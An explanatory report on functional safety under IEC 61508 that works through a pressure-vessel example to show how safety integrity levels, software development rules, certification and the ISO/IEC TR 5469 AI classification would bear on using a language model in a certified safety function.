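# Could a language model ever be assigned a certified safety function?

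## What is a safety function, and how is risk reduction shared out?

Functional safety is the part of safety engineering that deals with active protection, meaning equipment that detects a dangerous condition and responds to it, for example by closing a valve before a vessel bursts or braking a train that has run past a red signal. The main international standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It first appeared in 1998, and the current edition dates from 2010. A third edition is close, and voting on its first part closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). Committees have derived industry-specific standards from IEC 61508, including IEC 61511 for process plants and ISO 26262 for cars. Independent companies such as TÜV and Exida examine products against IEC 61508 and issue certificates. Without evidence of safety, a manufacturer may lose access to the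 market and a plant may have to stop operating.

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can already issue commands to other software, and an engineer could connect one to a valve. Whether anyone could certify the result depends on what counts as a safety function and how much risk reduction that function must provide.

IEC 61508 addressed an earlier unfamiliar technology, the programmable controller. According to *Functional Safety*, a university course text (Lundteigen, 2026), plants built their protective logic from electromechanical relays until the 1980s. When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers doubted that they belonged in safety systems, because software was harder to inspect than wiring, its faults could stay hidden until a rare condition triggered them, and people could change it too easily. Industry came to accept programmable controllers for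 safety, but only under certain conditions. A language model would have to meet those conditions or be used in a way that avoids them.

### The terms

Any analysis starts from the equipment under control (EUC), which is the plant, machine or vehicle whose hazards are in question. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is one that may result in harm. In a vessel full of compressed gas, the gas is the hazard, and a rise in pressure beyond what the walls can withstand is the hazardous event. A safety function is a function "intended to achieve or maintain a safe state for the EUC" with respect to one specific hazardous event. These definitions are from the 2010 edition and recur in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety that the Bureau of Indian Standards reissued as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A Schneider Electric glossary, using wording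 from IEC 61511, defines a safe state as roughly the state in which the process is safe. For the vessel, that might mean that the inlet is closed and the pressure is back under the limit.

A safety function must address a specific hazardous event, so a device that makes a plant safer in some general way does not perform one. Somebody has to write down which event the function prevents, what triggers the function, what it does and how fast. *SIL Methodology*, a brochure from the engineering company ABB, gives the example of a pressure tank. To prevent a rupture, a named valve must open within two seconds once the pressure reaches 2.6 bar. IEC (2004), in a basic guide to its own standard, uses a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When someone lifts the cover by 5 mm, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second. The same guide contrasts a sensor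 that cuts the power to an overheating motor with insulation that withstands the heat. Both protect against the same hazard, but the insulation falls outside functional safety because it does not detect the heat or act in response.

Ordinary control is the job of the EUC control system, which takes signals from the process or an operator and produces the outputs that make the equipment run as intended. On the vessel, it continually adjusts the outlet valve to hold the pressure steady. The vessel's safety function, by contrast, may do nothing for ten years and then have to act once, quite possibly because the controller has failed. The two can use the same kind of hardware, and one system can do both jobs. But if a control system carries out a safety function, IEC counts it as safety-related, with all the requirements that follow.

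Keeping a controller out of that category also takes work. Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System Have To...*, which reproduces an answer from the IEC's website, summarises the conditions. The analyst must assume a dangerous failure rate above 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about once in eleven years, and then show that the controller's actual rate is no higher than the assumed one. The analyst must also identify all the controller's reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes, and the controller must be separate from and independent of every safety-related system. So nobody may justify less protection by claiming that an ordinary controller is very reliable.

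### From a hazard to a number

To calculate how dependable a safety function must be, engineers start with the plant and consider the safety function last.

Hazards are usually identified in a workshop. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), people who know how the plant is designed, operated and maintained go through it section by section. They combine process parameters such as pressure, flow or temperature with guidewords such as "more", "no" or "reverse", and ask what could cause each deviation and what would follow. For the vessel, "more pressure" could occur if the outlet valve closes when it should not and gas keeps flowing in, which could burst the vessel.

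The analyst next estimates how often the event would occur if no protection acted. Johnson's *IEC 61508 (Definitions)* adds a note to the definition of EUC risk, reminding analysts that they should assess it independently of the countermeasures. The figures come from operating experience, expert judgement or handbooks of failure data. Suppose the vessel suffers 0.1 overpressure events a year, or one every ten years. If the controller causes all of them, its failure rate is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, which is close to the lowest rate an analyst may assume for an ordinary controller.

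The tolerable frequency is more a social choice than a technical one. The first edition of IEC 61508 tied tolerable risk to "the current values of society", which authorities, companies and industries turn into figures. According to Lundteigen, the offshore oil and gas industry often accepts the loss of a main safety provision, such as the escape routes or the control room, no more than once in 10,000 years. The limit for a single event that could lead to such a loss is typically ten times stricter. If the tolerable frequency for the vessel is 0.00002 bursts a year, or one in 50,000 years, the plant has to cut the frequency of bursts by a factor of 5,000 in all.

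No single device has to supply the whole factor. In the introduction to the 2010 edition, IEC describes safety as usually achieved by several protective systems that rely on different technologies, which engineers call layers of protection. The vessel has a relief valve, a mechanical device that opens under excess pressure and vents the gas. Its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the average chance that it fails when needed, is 0.01. IEC 61508 assigns no level to a purely mechanical valve, but engineers can still count it in the calculation. With the relief valve alone, the vessel would burst 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, or once in a thousand years, which is fifty times too often.

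The remaining gap goes to a safety function, here an automatic shutdown that closes the inlet valve when the pressure gets too high:

required PFD = tolerable frequency ÷ (event frequency × PFD of the other layers) = 0.00002 ÷ (0.1 × 0.01) = 0.02

The shutdown may fail on one demand in fifty. Its risk reduction factor, which is one divided by the PFD, is therefore 50. This puts it in SIL 1, the lowest of the standard's four grades.

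This result depends heavily on the relief valve. In a similar example with a separator tank, Lundteigen credits the relief valve with a factor of only 10. With that figure, the shutdown on the vessel would need a PFD of 0.002 (SIL 2), and with no relief valve it would need 0.0002 (SIL 3). The vessel and its contents are the same in all three cases. A safety integrity level measures the risk reduction still needed after the other layers are counted, so it indicates little about how dangerous the equipment is.

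Real analyses also cover more than one cause. Layers of protection analysis (LOPA), a method that the US Center for Chemical Process Safety developed, lists each cause in its own table row, multiplies its frequency by the failure probability of every layer that works against it, and adds up the results. In Lundteigen's worked example, a tank explosion was expected once in 833 years with the existing layers, but the limit was once in 10,000 years. Adding a safety function with a PFD of 0.05 reduced the frequency to once in 16,667 years. The ordinary control system can also be included as a layer, but it can be credited with reducing the frequency by a factor of 10 at most, and it gets no credit when it caused the problem itself.

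This multiplication assumes that the layers fail independently, and that assumption can be wrong by a lot. Suppose that on one demand in a thousand, sticky deposits in the vessel block both the relief valve and the pipe to the pressure sensor. If the layers failed independently, both would fail on only one demand in five thousand (0.01 × 0.02). The deposits alone would then cause 0.0001 bursts a year, five times the tolerable frequency, even though each layer still meets its own target. Engineers call this a common cause failure.

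### The four levels

IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, and each corresponds to a band of failure probabilities or failure rates.

| Level | PFD (low demand) | Risk reduction factor | PFH: dangerous failures per hour (high demand or continuous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | over 10, up to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | over 100, up to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
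| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | over 1,000, up to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | over 10,000, up to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |

Which target applies depends on how often the plant needs the function. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) puts the dividing line at one demand a year, and a low-demand function acts no more often than that. It is idle most of the time, so a fault such as a stuck valve can stay hidden until a test or a real emergency reveals it. The useful measure is therefore the PFD, the chance that the function will not work when needed. The vessel's shutdown, with one demand in ten years, is a low-demand function.

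A high-demand function acts more than once a year, and a continuous-mode function acts all the time to keep the equipment safe. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* gives furnace burner control and fly-by-wire aircraft controls as examples of continuous mode. When such a function fails dangerously, a hazard follows unless another system prevents it, so the function is measured by its rate of dangerous failures per hour, or PFH. The PFH band for SIL 1 corresponds to one dangerous failure in roughly 11 to 110 years of operation, and the band for SIL 4 to one in roughly 11,000 to 110,000 years.

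The scale has practical limits at both ends. If a single system can provide all the protection a plant needs and the requirement is weaker than SIL 1, IEC 61508 does not apply. At the other end, engineers regard a PFD below 0.00001 as unrealistic and redesign the plant instead. Some industries rule out even SIL 4 as impractical to build and operate, according to Lundteigen, while railway signalling uses it widely because railways have few other systems to share the risk reduction.

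One reason to have levels in addition to the numerical PFD is that PFD and PFH leave out some kinds of failure and give an engineer little guidance on how to write software or organise the work. The level addresses this by also setting how strict the design rules and the evidence must be.

### A level belongs to the whole function

Omron's *What Is Meant By A SILn System, Subsystem Or Component?*, another text from the IEC's website, explains that a safety integrity level is a property of the complete chain from sensor through logic to actuator, not of a single component. On the blade machine, that chain includes the switch on the cover, the circuit, the motor and the brake. When suppliers advertise a "SIL 2 sensor" or a "SIL 3 controller", the label means that the component can support safety functions up to that level. A chain of suitably rated parts can still miss its target, for instance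 if someone installs one of them wrongly.

According to Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean In The Context Of Safety Integrity...*, software, too, has no safety integrity level in isolation and can only support a particular function at some level once it is part of a system. A certificate for a "SIL 2 language model" could therefore mean, at most, that the model is suitable for use in safety functions up to SIL 2.

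The parts of the chain also have to share the function's allowed PFD. On the vessel, the shutdown fails if the pressure sensor, the logic or the inlet valve fails, and for small probabilities the three PFDs roughly add up. Suppose the sensor has a PFD of 0.004 and the inlet valve 0.012. Together they account for 0.016 of the 0.02 allowed. Whatever does the logic must therefore fail on no more than 0.004 of demands, or one in 250, although the function as a whole is allowed to fail on one in fifty.

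### Where a language model could fit

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a training program has adjusted on a huge body of text until the model predicts the next fragment of text well. In use, it takes text as input and computes a probability for every possible next fragment. Software then picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so the same input can produce different outputs. The operator steers the model's behaviour with a prompt, a set of instructions in ordinary language that the model receives with the rest of its input. The model is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data and not from a written design that specifies what it will do in each situation. To act on a pressure vessel, it would need conventional software to turn sensor readings into text and to turn its output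 into a command.

A language model could be used in four places in the pressure vessel example. As the controller that adjusts the outlet valve, it would receive no safety credit, but its mistakes would determine how often the layers behind it had to act. If overpressure events rose from one every ten years to one a year, the shutdown would need a PFD of 0.002 and would move from SIL 1 to SIL 2. The owner would also have to identify the controller's foreseeable dangerous failure modes, which is much harder for a language model than for a conventional control loop with a few settings. Without any independent layers behind it, the controller would itself be performing a safety function in continuous mode. Even at SIL 1, a model that made one decision a second could then make no more than one dangerous error in 360 million decisions.

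The model could also be the logic of the safety function, between the pressure sensor and the inlet valve. That would be an odd choice for this vessel, since the logic only has to compare one reading with one limit. A model is more tempting where no simple limit captures the danger, for example when the evidence of a leak is a camera picture or an operator's note. In *AI and Functional safety*, a set of slides for an industry event, Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024) foresee AI inside a safety function only "in rare cases". They see easier uses in the paperwork around it, such as checking a hazard analysis against earlier ones or sorting failure reports.

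As a monitor, the model would watch the other equipment and report a sensor that drifts or a command that looks wrong. It would not close the inlet valve itself. But if the plant relied on it to find faults, any fault it missed would stay hidden until the next test, and the real PFD of the shutdown would be higher than calculated.

Last, the model could advise the operator by explaining an alarm and recommending what to do. IEC's examples of safety-related systems include a decision support tool whose wrong results affect safety, and IEC counts an operator's critical actions as part of the system that carries out a safety function. Analysts allow only limited credit for a human response to an alarm. But if the calculation for the vessel takes credit for an operator closing the inlet valve, and the operator relies on the model to know when to close it, then the model is part of the safety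 function, even though the operator makes the decision.

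## What evidence does each integrity level require?

The vessel's shutdown needs a PFD of 0.02, which falls in SIL 1. Its designers must produce two kinds of evidence to claim that level, because equipment fails in two ways.

A random hardware failure comes from wear or chance in a physical part, such as a cracked solder joint or a weak spring. Nobody can predict when a particular sensor will fail, but large numbers of identical sensors fail at a fairly steady rate, which engineers can use in calculations. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or procedure, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. If a programmer enters a pressure limit of 26 bar instead of 2.6, every copy of the program will always leave the inlet valve open at 3 bar.

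The calculation for random failures can be short. For a single device that technicians test at regular intervals, it is roughly:

PFD ≈ λ × τ ÷ 2

Here λ is the rate of dangerous failures that stay hidden until a test, and τ is the time between tests. A hidden failure can begin at any moment between two tests, so on average it lasts half the interval. The vessel's pressure sensor has a PFD of 0.004. With one test a year, that corresponds to 0.008 hidden failures a year, or one every 125 years. Testing every six months would halve the PFD.

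For systematic failures, such as those caused by a programmer's mistake, IEC 61508 sets rules for how people specify, design, check and change the system. Testing more often would not correct such a mistake. The rules become stricter as the integrity level rises.

### Why software has no failure rate of its own

Software does not wear out, so all its faults are systematic. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) explains that a method that considers only random failures therefore cannot be used to deduce software's reliability. A faulty program may still seem to fail at random, because the situations that trigger the fault occur at random. But its failure rate depends on the plant as much as on the program. A fault that appears only when the pressure rises during a restart could cause a failure every month in a plant that restarts daily, but never in one that runs all year without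 restarting.

According to the software part of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), engineers cannot in general quantify the probability of systematic failures. Designers may still treat the target PFD or PFH as achieved if they have met all the requirements. The vessel's logic is allowed to fail on up to 0.004 of demands. The designers compare that limit with a failure probability calculated for the controller's hardware, without adding anything for its software.

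*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) calls this approach "production excellence". Developers apply more rigorous techniques for a higher SIL, and that rigour takes the place of a measured failure rate.

The weak point is the link between the techniques used and the integrity achieved. IEC bases its rules on industrial experience and judgement, and warns that choosing techniques from its lists does not by itself guarantee the required integrity. No one has measured how many failures a given technique prevents. Still, anyone who wants to certify a language model through the normal route for software needs a different kind of evidence from a low error rate on a test set.

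### What the hardware must show

IEC 61508 limits the integrity level allowed for a given hardware structure, however low its calculated probability of failure on demand (PFD). The standard sets these limits, called architectural constraints, because the PFD is calculated from failure rates that can be optimistic.

The limits depend on three things. One is hardware fault tolerance, the number of dangerous faults that a subsystem can have and still do its job. A single pressure sensor has a fault tolerance of 0. Two sensors have a fault tolerance of 1 if either can trigger the shutdown alone. Three sensors also have a fault tolerance of 1 if any two of them must agree to trigger it.

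Another is the safe failure fraction, the share of a device's failures that either lead to the safe state or come to light quickly:

safe failure fraction = (safe failures + detected dangerous failures) ÷ all safe and dangerous failures

Suppose a pressure sensor has 800 failures in a billion hours of operation. In 400 of them it triggers an unnecessary shutdown, which is safe. Another 280 are dangerous, but the built-in diagnostics detect them. The remaining 120 are dangerous and undetected. The safe failure fraction is 680 ÷ 800, or 85%. Designers may count a detected dangerous failure toward this fraction only if someone repairs it quickly enough or the equipment goes to its safe state.

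The last factor is the type of device. Type A devices are simple, with known failure modes, predictable behaviour when they fail and enough failure data. A device that lacks any of these is type B. Valves and switches are generally type A. Controllers are usually type B, because nobody can be certain of all the ways a processor and its software may fail. A computer running a language model would be type B for the same reason.

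| Safe failure fraction | Type A, tolerance 0 | Type A, tolerance 1 | Type B, tolerance 0 | Type B, tolerance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | Not allowed | SIL 1 |
| 60% to 90% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 90% to 99% | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| Above 99% | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |

Lundteigen works through an example of a shutdown function that needs SIL 2, starting with one pressure sensor, one controller and one valve. The valve is type A with a safe failure fraction of 62%, and the controller is type B with 95%, so one of each is acceptable. But the sensor is type B with 85%, and a single sensor of that kind supports only SIL 1. The designers have to add a second sensor, even if the probability of failure on demand was already low enough with one.

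Manufacturers with extensive field data can use another set of rules, which doesn't use the safe failure fraction and allows single devices for SIL 1 and for low-demand functions at SIL 2. There is no agreed minimum amount of data, but the certification company Exida suggests 30 million operating hours across at least ten applications. A product with a thousand units in service would take 3.4 years to accumulate those hours, and a hardware or software upgrade can invalidate the earlier data.

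Fault tolerance protects only against random failures. If two controllers run the same program, and an error in that program keeps the inlet valve open at 3 bar, both controllers will leave it open.

### How developers are supposed to write the software

IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard, divides development into phases, usually drawn as a V. Developers work from the general to the specific down the left side, then test in the reverse order up the right side.

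Suppose the software must close the inlet valve on high pressure. The developers first write this requirement into a software safety requirements specification, along with the response time, the operating modes and what should happen if the sensor signal is invalid. They then design an architecture that divides the work among an input module, a controller and an output module, followed by a detailed design that specifies the card and channel to which the sensor is connected. They write the code only after completing these steps. They test the individual modules, then the modules combined, and finally the finished software, which they compare with the original requirements. IEC permits other ways of organising the work if they meet the same objectives.

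Much therefore depends on the specification. The 61508 Association's guide for assessors, *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), lists what the specification must achieve at every level. Its requirements must be complete, precise, unambiguous and testable, and must cover every operating mode, transitions between modes, invalid inputs and protection from malicious action. At SIL 1 and 2, carefully structured ordinary language may be enough.

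Change control is just as basic. Developers must identify every version of the specifications, code, tests and tools, and must analyse the impact of a change before approving it. They must also be able to rebuild earlier versions. The owner of the master copies must keep them for as long as the software is in service.

For each phase, the standard has tables of techniques with a grade for every SIL. "Highly recommended" (HR) means that developers who leave a technique out must explain why. "Recommended" (R) is weaker, a dash means no recommendation either way, and "not recommended" (NR) means that anyone who uses the technique must justify it. These rows come from the 2010 edition, as reproduced in Parasoft's *Guide to Achieving Functional Safety in Industrial Automation*, a white paper from a maker of testing tools:

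| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular design | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| Static analysis | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Tests that execute every statement | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Tests that isolate the effect of every condition | R | R | R | HR |
| Formal design methods | – | R | R | HR |

Modular design divides a program into small parts with clear boundaries, so that a person can understand and test each one. It has the top grade at every integrity level. In static analysis, people or tools examine the code without running it and look for errors, such as a variable that the program reads before giving it a value.

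The two rows on tests concern structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests exercise. Suppose one line closes the valve if the pressure is high or an operator presses a button. A single test with high pressure executes every statement. To isolate the effect of each condition, the developers need at least three tests: one with high pressure alone, one with the button alone, and one with neither. This kind of coverage is called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

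Formal methods replace ordinary language with mathematics, so developers can prove that a design meets its specification. IEC (2024) has issued a separate technical specification on using formal methods for safety software.

Developers also have some choice in how rigorously they apply a technique. The 61508 Association quotes a three-step scale from an informative annex of the standard. The lowest step has few or no objective criteria for success, as in field trials and black-box tests that rely on the tester's judgement. The middle step requires objective criteria, such as a coverage figure, and the top step requires systematic reasoning, such as a formal proof. The lowest step is enough for SIL 1 and 2. SIL 3 calls for the middle step where available, and SIL 4 for the highest step available.

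According to the 61508 Association, developers may use methods that aren't in the tables if the assessor finds them appropriate for the requirement and the SIL. Some of the tables' labels are vague. *Software-Richtlinien für IEC 61508*, a German book chapter on software guidelines, proposes adding a commentary to each label, which for "formal methods" would be as long as a short essay. According to *AI at work* (2021), the tables list artificial intelligence as a means of correcting faults, and at SIL 1 they neither recommend it nor advise against it.

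The developers cannot negotiate away the purpose of the techniques. *Can AI Code Be Safe?*, a blog post from the chip manufacturer Analog Devices, lists sixteen properties that the evidence has to show, including completeness, correctness, freedom from ambiguity, simplicity, predictability, repeatability and the ability to be safely modified. More than 200 requirements in the standard contribute to these properties. So a developer who proposed a new technique for a new kind of software would have to explain which of the properties it supports and how.

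### Three routes for a component

Few companies write all the software in a safety system. For the parts they buy, the standard uses systematic capability, a grade from SC 1 to SC 4 that expresses confidence that a component's systematic failures are under control. A component with SC 2 can serve in functions up to SIL 2 if the buyer follows its safety manual. According to Analog Devices, the third edition will correct "SIL" to "SC" in the headings of the 2010 software tables.

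A component can obtain its systematic capability in three ways.

In compliant development, the standard case, the supplier follows the lifecycle from the start, selects techniques for the intended grade and keeps the records. The buyer receives a safety manual that explains how to configure the component and under what conditions its grade is valid. This route is hard to take once the component has been built, because a supplier that never wrote a specification cannot show that the design followed from one.

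The second possibility is to show from its operating history that the component is proven in use. IEC (2016) has published detailed requirements for reusing software in this way, but only for SIL 1 and SIL 2 functions. Risknowlogy's *Use of trusted/verified software elements* (2025), a consultancy's guide, adds that the demands in that history must be representative of the new application, and that the justification covers only one particular application, configuration and environment. The buyer of a bought-in component would need records from other users, assurance that those users noticed and reported failures, and a version that has not changed since those records were made. Frequent updates weaken the argument, because the old record may not apply to the new version. How much failure-free operation is enough is a separate statistical question.

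Proven in use also has limits that better records cannot remove. Omron's *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware...* (2025) lists three requirements that proven in use cannot replace: the architectural constraints, the calculation for random hardware failures and the rules on how the system behaves when it detects a fault.

The remaining route is to assess existing software that its developers did not write to the standard. The assessor works with whatever evidence exists, such as test reports, reviews and design documents, and the buyer fills the gaps. The buyer must specify what the component has to do in the new application as precisely as for newly written software, and needs evidence that reviews and tests covered all of the component's design and code. The buyer must also show that any functions the application does not need cannot interfere with safety. In practice, the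 supplier has to share its development records. An assessor would have little to examine if buyers could reach the component only through an online interface, with no access to its design.

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) identifies "proven in use" clauses in both the automotive standard ISO 26262 and the machinery standard ISO 13849.

### Who checks, and what a certificate means

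An assessor has to be competent and independent. How independent depends on the SIL, as the 61508 Association's guide sets out:

| Level | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | A person with no part in the work |
| SIL 2 | A person with no part in the work, or a separate department |
| SIL 3 | A separate department, or a separate organisation |
| SIL 4 | A separate organisation |

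Where the table gives two options, the stricter one is more appropriate if the design is complex, the technology is new or the developers have little experience with similar designs. A language model would meet all three conditions, so it would need assessors from a separate department at SIL 2 and from a separate organisation at SIL 3. At SIL 1, one competent colleague who had no part in the development could do the assessment. Where the table calls for a separate organisation, a company may use its own staff if it has a suitably separate internal unit. IEC (2025), a draft of the third edition's first part, sets separate minimum levels of independence for verification, for validation, and for audit and assessment.

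Manufacturers usually go to an outside certifier for a certificate that would persuade a customer, because an internal assessment does not produce one. IEC does not certify anything and accepts no responsibility for the companies that do. According to the 61508 Association, a certifier must not issue a certificate until all relevant aspects of the product conform, including the general management requirements and, if it is in scope, the hardware. The certifier may always issue a report that lists what is missing. A supplier whose language model satisfied most of the standard could therefore obtain a useful report but not a certificate.

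A certificate records an assessor's conclusion that a product meets the standard up to a stated level when used as its safety manual directs. In Lundteigen's example, TÜV SÜD certified an ABB safety controller whose manual bans loops in one of the controller's programming languages and permits another language only up to SIL 2. A customer who ignores such a rule can no longer rely on the certificate.

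A certified product can still have faults, because assessors work from samples. When they review a plant's safety system, one or two people typically spend a few days preparing and another day or two on site, where they check the main documents and interview staff. A certified device may also be unsuitable for the job. Lundteigen gives the example of level sensors, which use several measuring principles. Only one or two of these may work reliably in a given tank.

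### Cars, machines and aircraft

Other industries grade safety functions too, but they start from different questions.

| Grade | Field | Weakest to strictest | What determines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety integrity level (SIL) | General, IEC 61508 | 1 to 4 | Risk reduction still needed after other layers |
| Automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) | Cars, ISO 26262 | A to D | Severity of harm, exposure, and whether the driver can keep control |
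| Performance level (PL) | Machinery, ISO 13849 | a to e | Severity of injury, exposure, and the chance of avoiding harm |
| Development assurance level (DAL) | Aircraft, DO-178C for software | E to A | Severity of the failure's effect on the aircraft and the people aboard |

The letters can mislead because the automotive and aviation scales run in opposite directions. D is the strictest automotive grade, but in aviation A is the strictest and D is the weakest grade that carries any software requirements.

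Performance levels convert to SILs most easily, because both have bands of dangerous failures per hour. PL b and PL c correspond to SIL 1, PL d to SIL 2 and PL e to SIL 3, while PL a is below the SIL scale. According to LDRA, a supplier of testing tools, ISO 13849 refers developers of the most demanding machinery software to IEC 61508. The conversion works only for functions with frequent or continuous demand, so a PFD such as the vessel's has no equivalent PL.

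There is no such conversion for ASIL and DAL. ISO 26262 has technique tables much like those in IEC 61508, with "highly recommended" as the top grade. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) shows that running independent software in parallel gets this grade only at ASIL D, while graceful degradation, which keeps the most important functions going after a fault, gets it from ASIL C. But the standards tighten their requirements at different levels. From SIL 3, IEC 61508 highly recommends tests that cover both outcomes of every decision in the code. ISO 26262 does so from ASIL B, according to the software company Qt, and in aviation such tests are mandatory at levels A and B. A plant owner could therefore learn something from an ASIL B certificate about how the developers tested a component, but could not enter it in the calculation for the vessel as SIL 1 or SIL 2.

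### The least that SIL 1 demands

A language model used in the vessel's shutdown would have to meet at least the requirements for SIL 1. The table combines the general rules from IEC, the checks that the 61508 Association applies at every level, the hardware limits from Lundteigen and the grades from Parasoft. It assumes compliant development, because the other two routes replace some of these requirements with other evidence.

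| Subject | Minimum at SIL 1 |
|---|---|
| Random hardware failure | A calculated PFD below 0.1, or a PFH below 10⁻⁵, for the whole chain from sensor to valve, and any stricter figure from the risk analysis (0.02 for the vessel) |
| Hardware structure | For a type B computer, a safe failure fraction of at least 60%, or a second channel if the fraction is lower |
| Specification | Complete, precise, unambiguous and testable requirements for every operating mode, including response times, invalid inputs and protection from malicious action |
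| Lifecycle | A written plan with defined phases, and a reason related to safety for any departure from the standard model |
| Design | Modular design, structured programming and a suitable, strongly typed programming language, or a reason for leaving any of them out |
| Testing | Functional tests against the specification, records of the results, and tests that enter every part of the program at least once |
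| Common causes | An analysis of single causes that could defeat several parts, and defences against the credible ones |
| Versions and changes | A unique identity for every version, an impact analysis before each change, new tests of whatever changed, and the ability to rebuild earlier versions |
| Assessment | A review by one competent person who had no part in the work |

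## What may a learned component do under today's standards and laws?

The SIL 1 requirements for the vessel's shutdown come from the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which was written for conventional programs. Engineers often cite the one row on artificial intelligence in its software tables as a ban. A 2024 technical report goes into more detail, classifying AI by its role and by how well engineers can check it, and the drafts of IEC 61508's third edition refer to that classification. The railway, car and aviation industries have been working on their own rules. In the European Union, manufacturers must also comply with legislation on machinery and AI.

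### The AI row in the 2010 edition

The row, "artificial intelligence – fault correction", is in the table of techniques for software architecture. It has a dash at SIL 1 and "not recommended" (NR) from SIL 2 to SIL 4. Analog Devices' blog post *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* treats the row as guidance on AI in general.

Taken literally, the row covers much less. Fault correction means that software detects something wrong in the system and works out a remedy. If the vessel had two pressure sensors and they disagreed, a simple program would close the inlet valve. A fault-correcting program might work out which sensor had failed and keep the plant running on the other.

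In a passage quoted by Analog Devices, IEC 61508-7, the standard's catalogue of techniques, says AI can support supervisory actions "in a very efficient way" in diverse channels, which are parallel systems of different design. It says this on the grounds that engineers could derive the rules directly from the specification and check them against it. That reasoning fits an expert system, a program made of hand-written if-then rules, but not a language model, which has no list of rules to check.

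A model that reads the sensors and closes the valve performs the safety function itself, so its developer could argue that the standard's row on fault correction does not apply. Even if that argument succeeded, the model would still have to meet every other requirement in the standard, which has no techniques for checking trained weights.

"Not recommended" is also weaker than a ban. A developer who wants to use such a technique must give the reasons during safety planning, relate them to the properties that the evidence has to show, and get the assessor's agreement. At SIL 2, a developer may therefore propose AI for fault correction, and the assessor may refuse it. The vessel's shutdown needs only SIL 1, where the row requires no justification, so the obstacles to using a language model there come from the rest of the standard.

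### How ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI

ISO/IEC TR 5469 came out in January 2024 to help developers with this gap. The text, as reissued by the Bureau of Indian Standards, states that mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI and that some explicitly forbid it. As a technical report, it sets no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it.

The report covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. It leaves out AI that makes a design inherently safer, such as by choosing thicker vessel walls, and AI that produces safety information for users.

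Its classification has two scales. The usage level describes how directly the AI bears on a safety function. The table applies the definitions to the pressure vessel:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and able to make the function's decisions automatically | A model reads the sensor and closes the inlet valve |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but unable to make those decisions automatically | A model checks whether the pressure sensor is drifting |
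| B1 | Used only during development, for a function in which automated decisions are possible | A model writes the shutdown program |
| B2 | Used only during development, with no automated decisions possible | A model helps engineers sort old failure reports |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A model controls the outlet valve and so changes how often the shutdown has to act |
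| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model writes production summaries on a separate computer |

The assessment of a diagnostic model at A2 can depend on whether the plant relies on it heavily or has many other ways to find the same fault. Level C also includes AI that clearly reduces risk somewhat but whose failure would leave the risk acceptable. For level D, the developer has to keep the AI separate and control its behaviour, for example with a sandbox, a closed-off environment from which a program cannot reach other software.

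The usage level has no fixed link to the integrity level. A model that closes a valve is at usage level A1 whether the function needs SIL 1 or SIL 4.

The technology class describes how far known methods can assure the AI:

- Class I: developers can build and review the technology using existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
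- Class III: existing standards are not enough, and no known methods can show that the technology has the properties it needs.

A technology is often in Class I because the relationship between its inputs and outputs is understood. Suppose engineers use data to fit a short formula that predicts the vessel's pressure from the gas temperature. They can compare the formula with the known physics and see where it stops being valid. If a phenomenon is too complex for any scientific model, the trained model may be neither transparent nor complete, and its developers will find it hard to show that it meets safety requirements.

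One product can contain elements from several classes. The software libraries that carry out a neural network's arithmetic are ordinary code, and developers can review them as Class I. According to the report, deep-learning models, which include language models, are more likely to be Class II or III. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise "Class I" software even if the part that makes the decisions belongs in another class.

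To find out whether a technology qualifies for Class II, developers divide the AI system into three stages: collecting data, extracting knowledge from it, and producing outputs. For each stage they choose the properties that matter, look for methods that can demonstrate them, and set acceptance criteria. For a model that detects gas leaks in camera pictures, one property at the data stage might be that the pictures cover night, fog and every kind of leak in the hazard analysis. The developers could check that each category has a minimum number of pictures, set beforehand. If they can't find an adequate method for demonstrating a property they need, the technology is Class III.

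The report then combines the two scales:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2 and C | Existing functional safety standards | A set of requirements suited to the usage level | No adequate properties and methods known at the time of publication |
| D | Existing functional safety standards | Existing functional safety standards | Existing functional safety standards |

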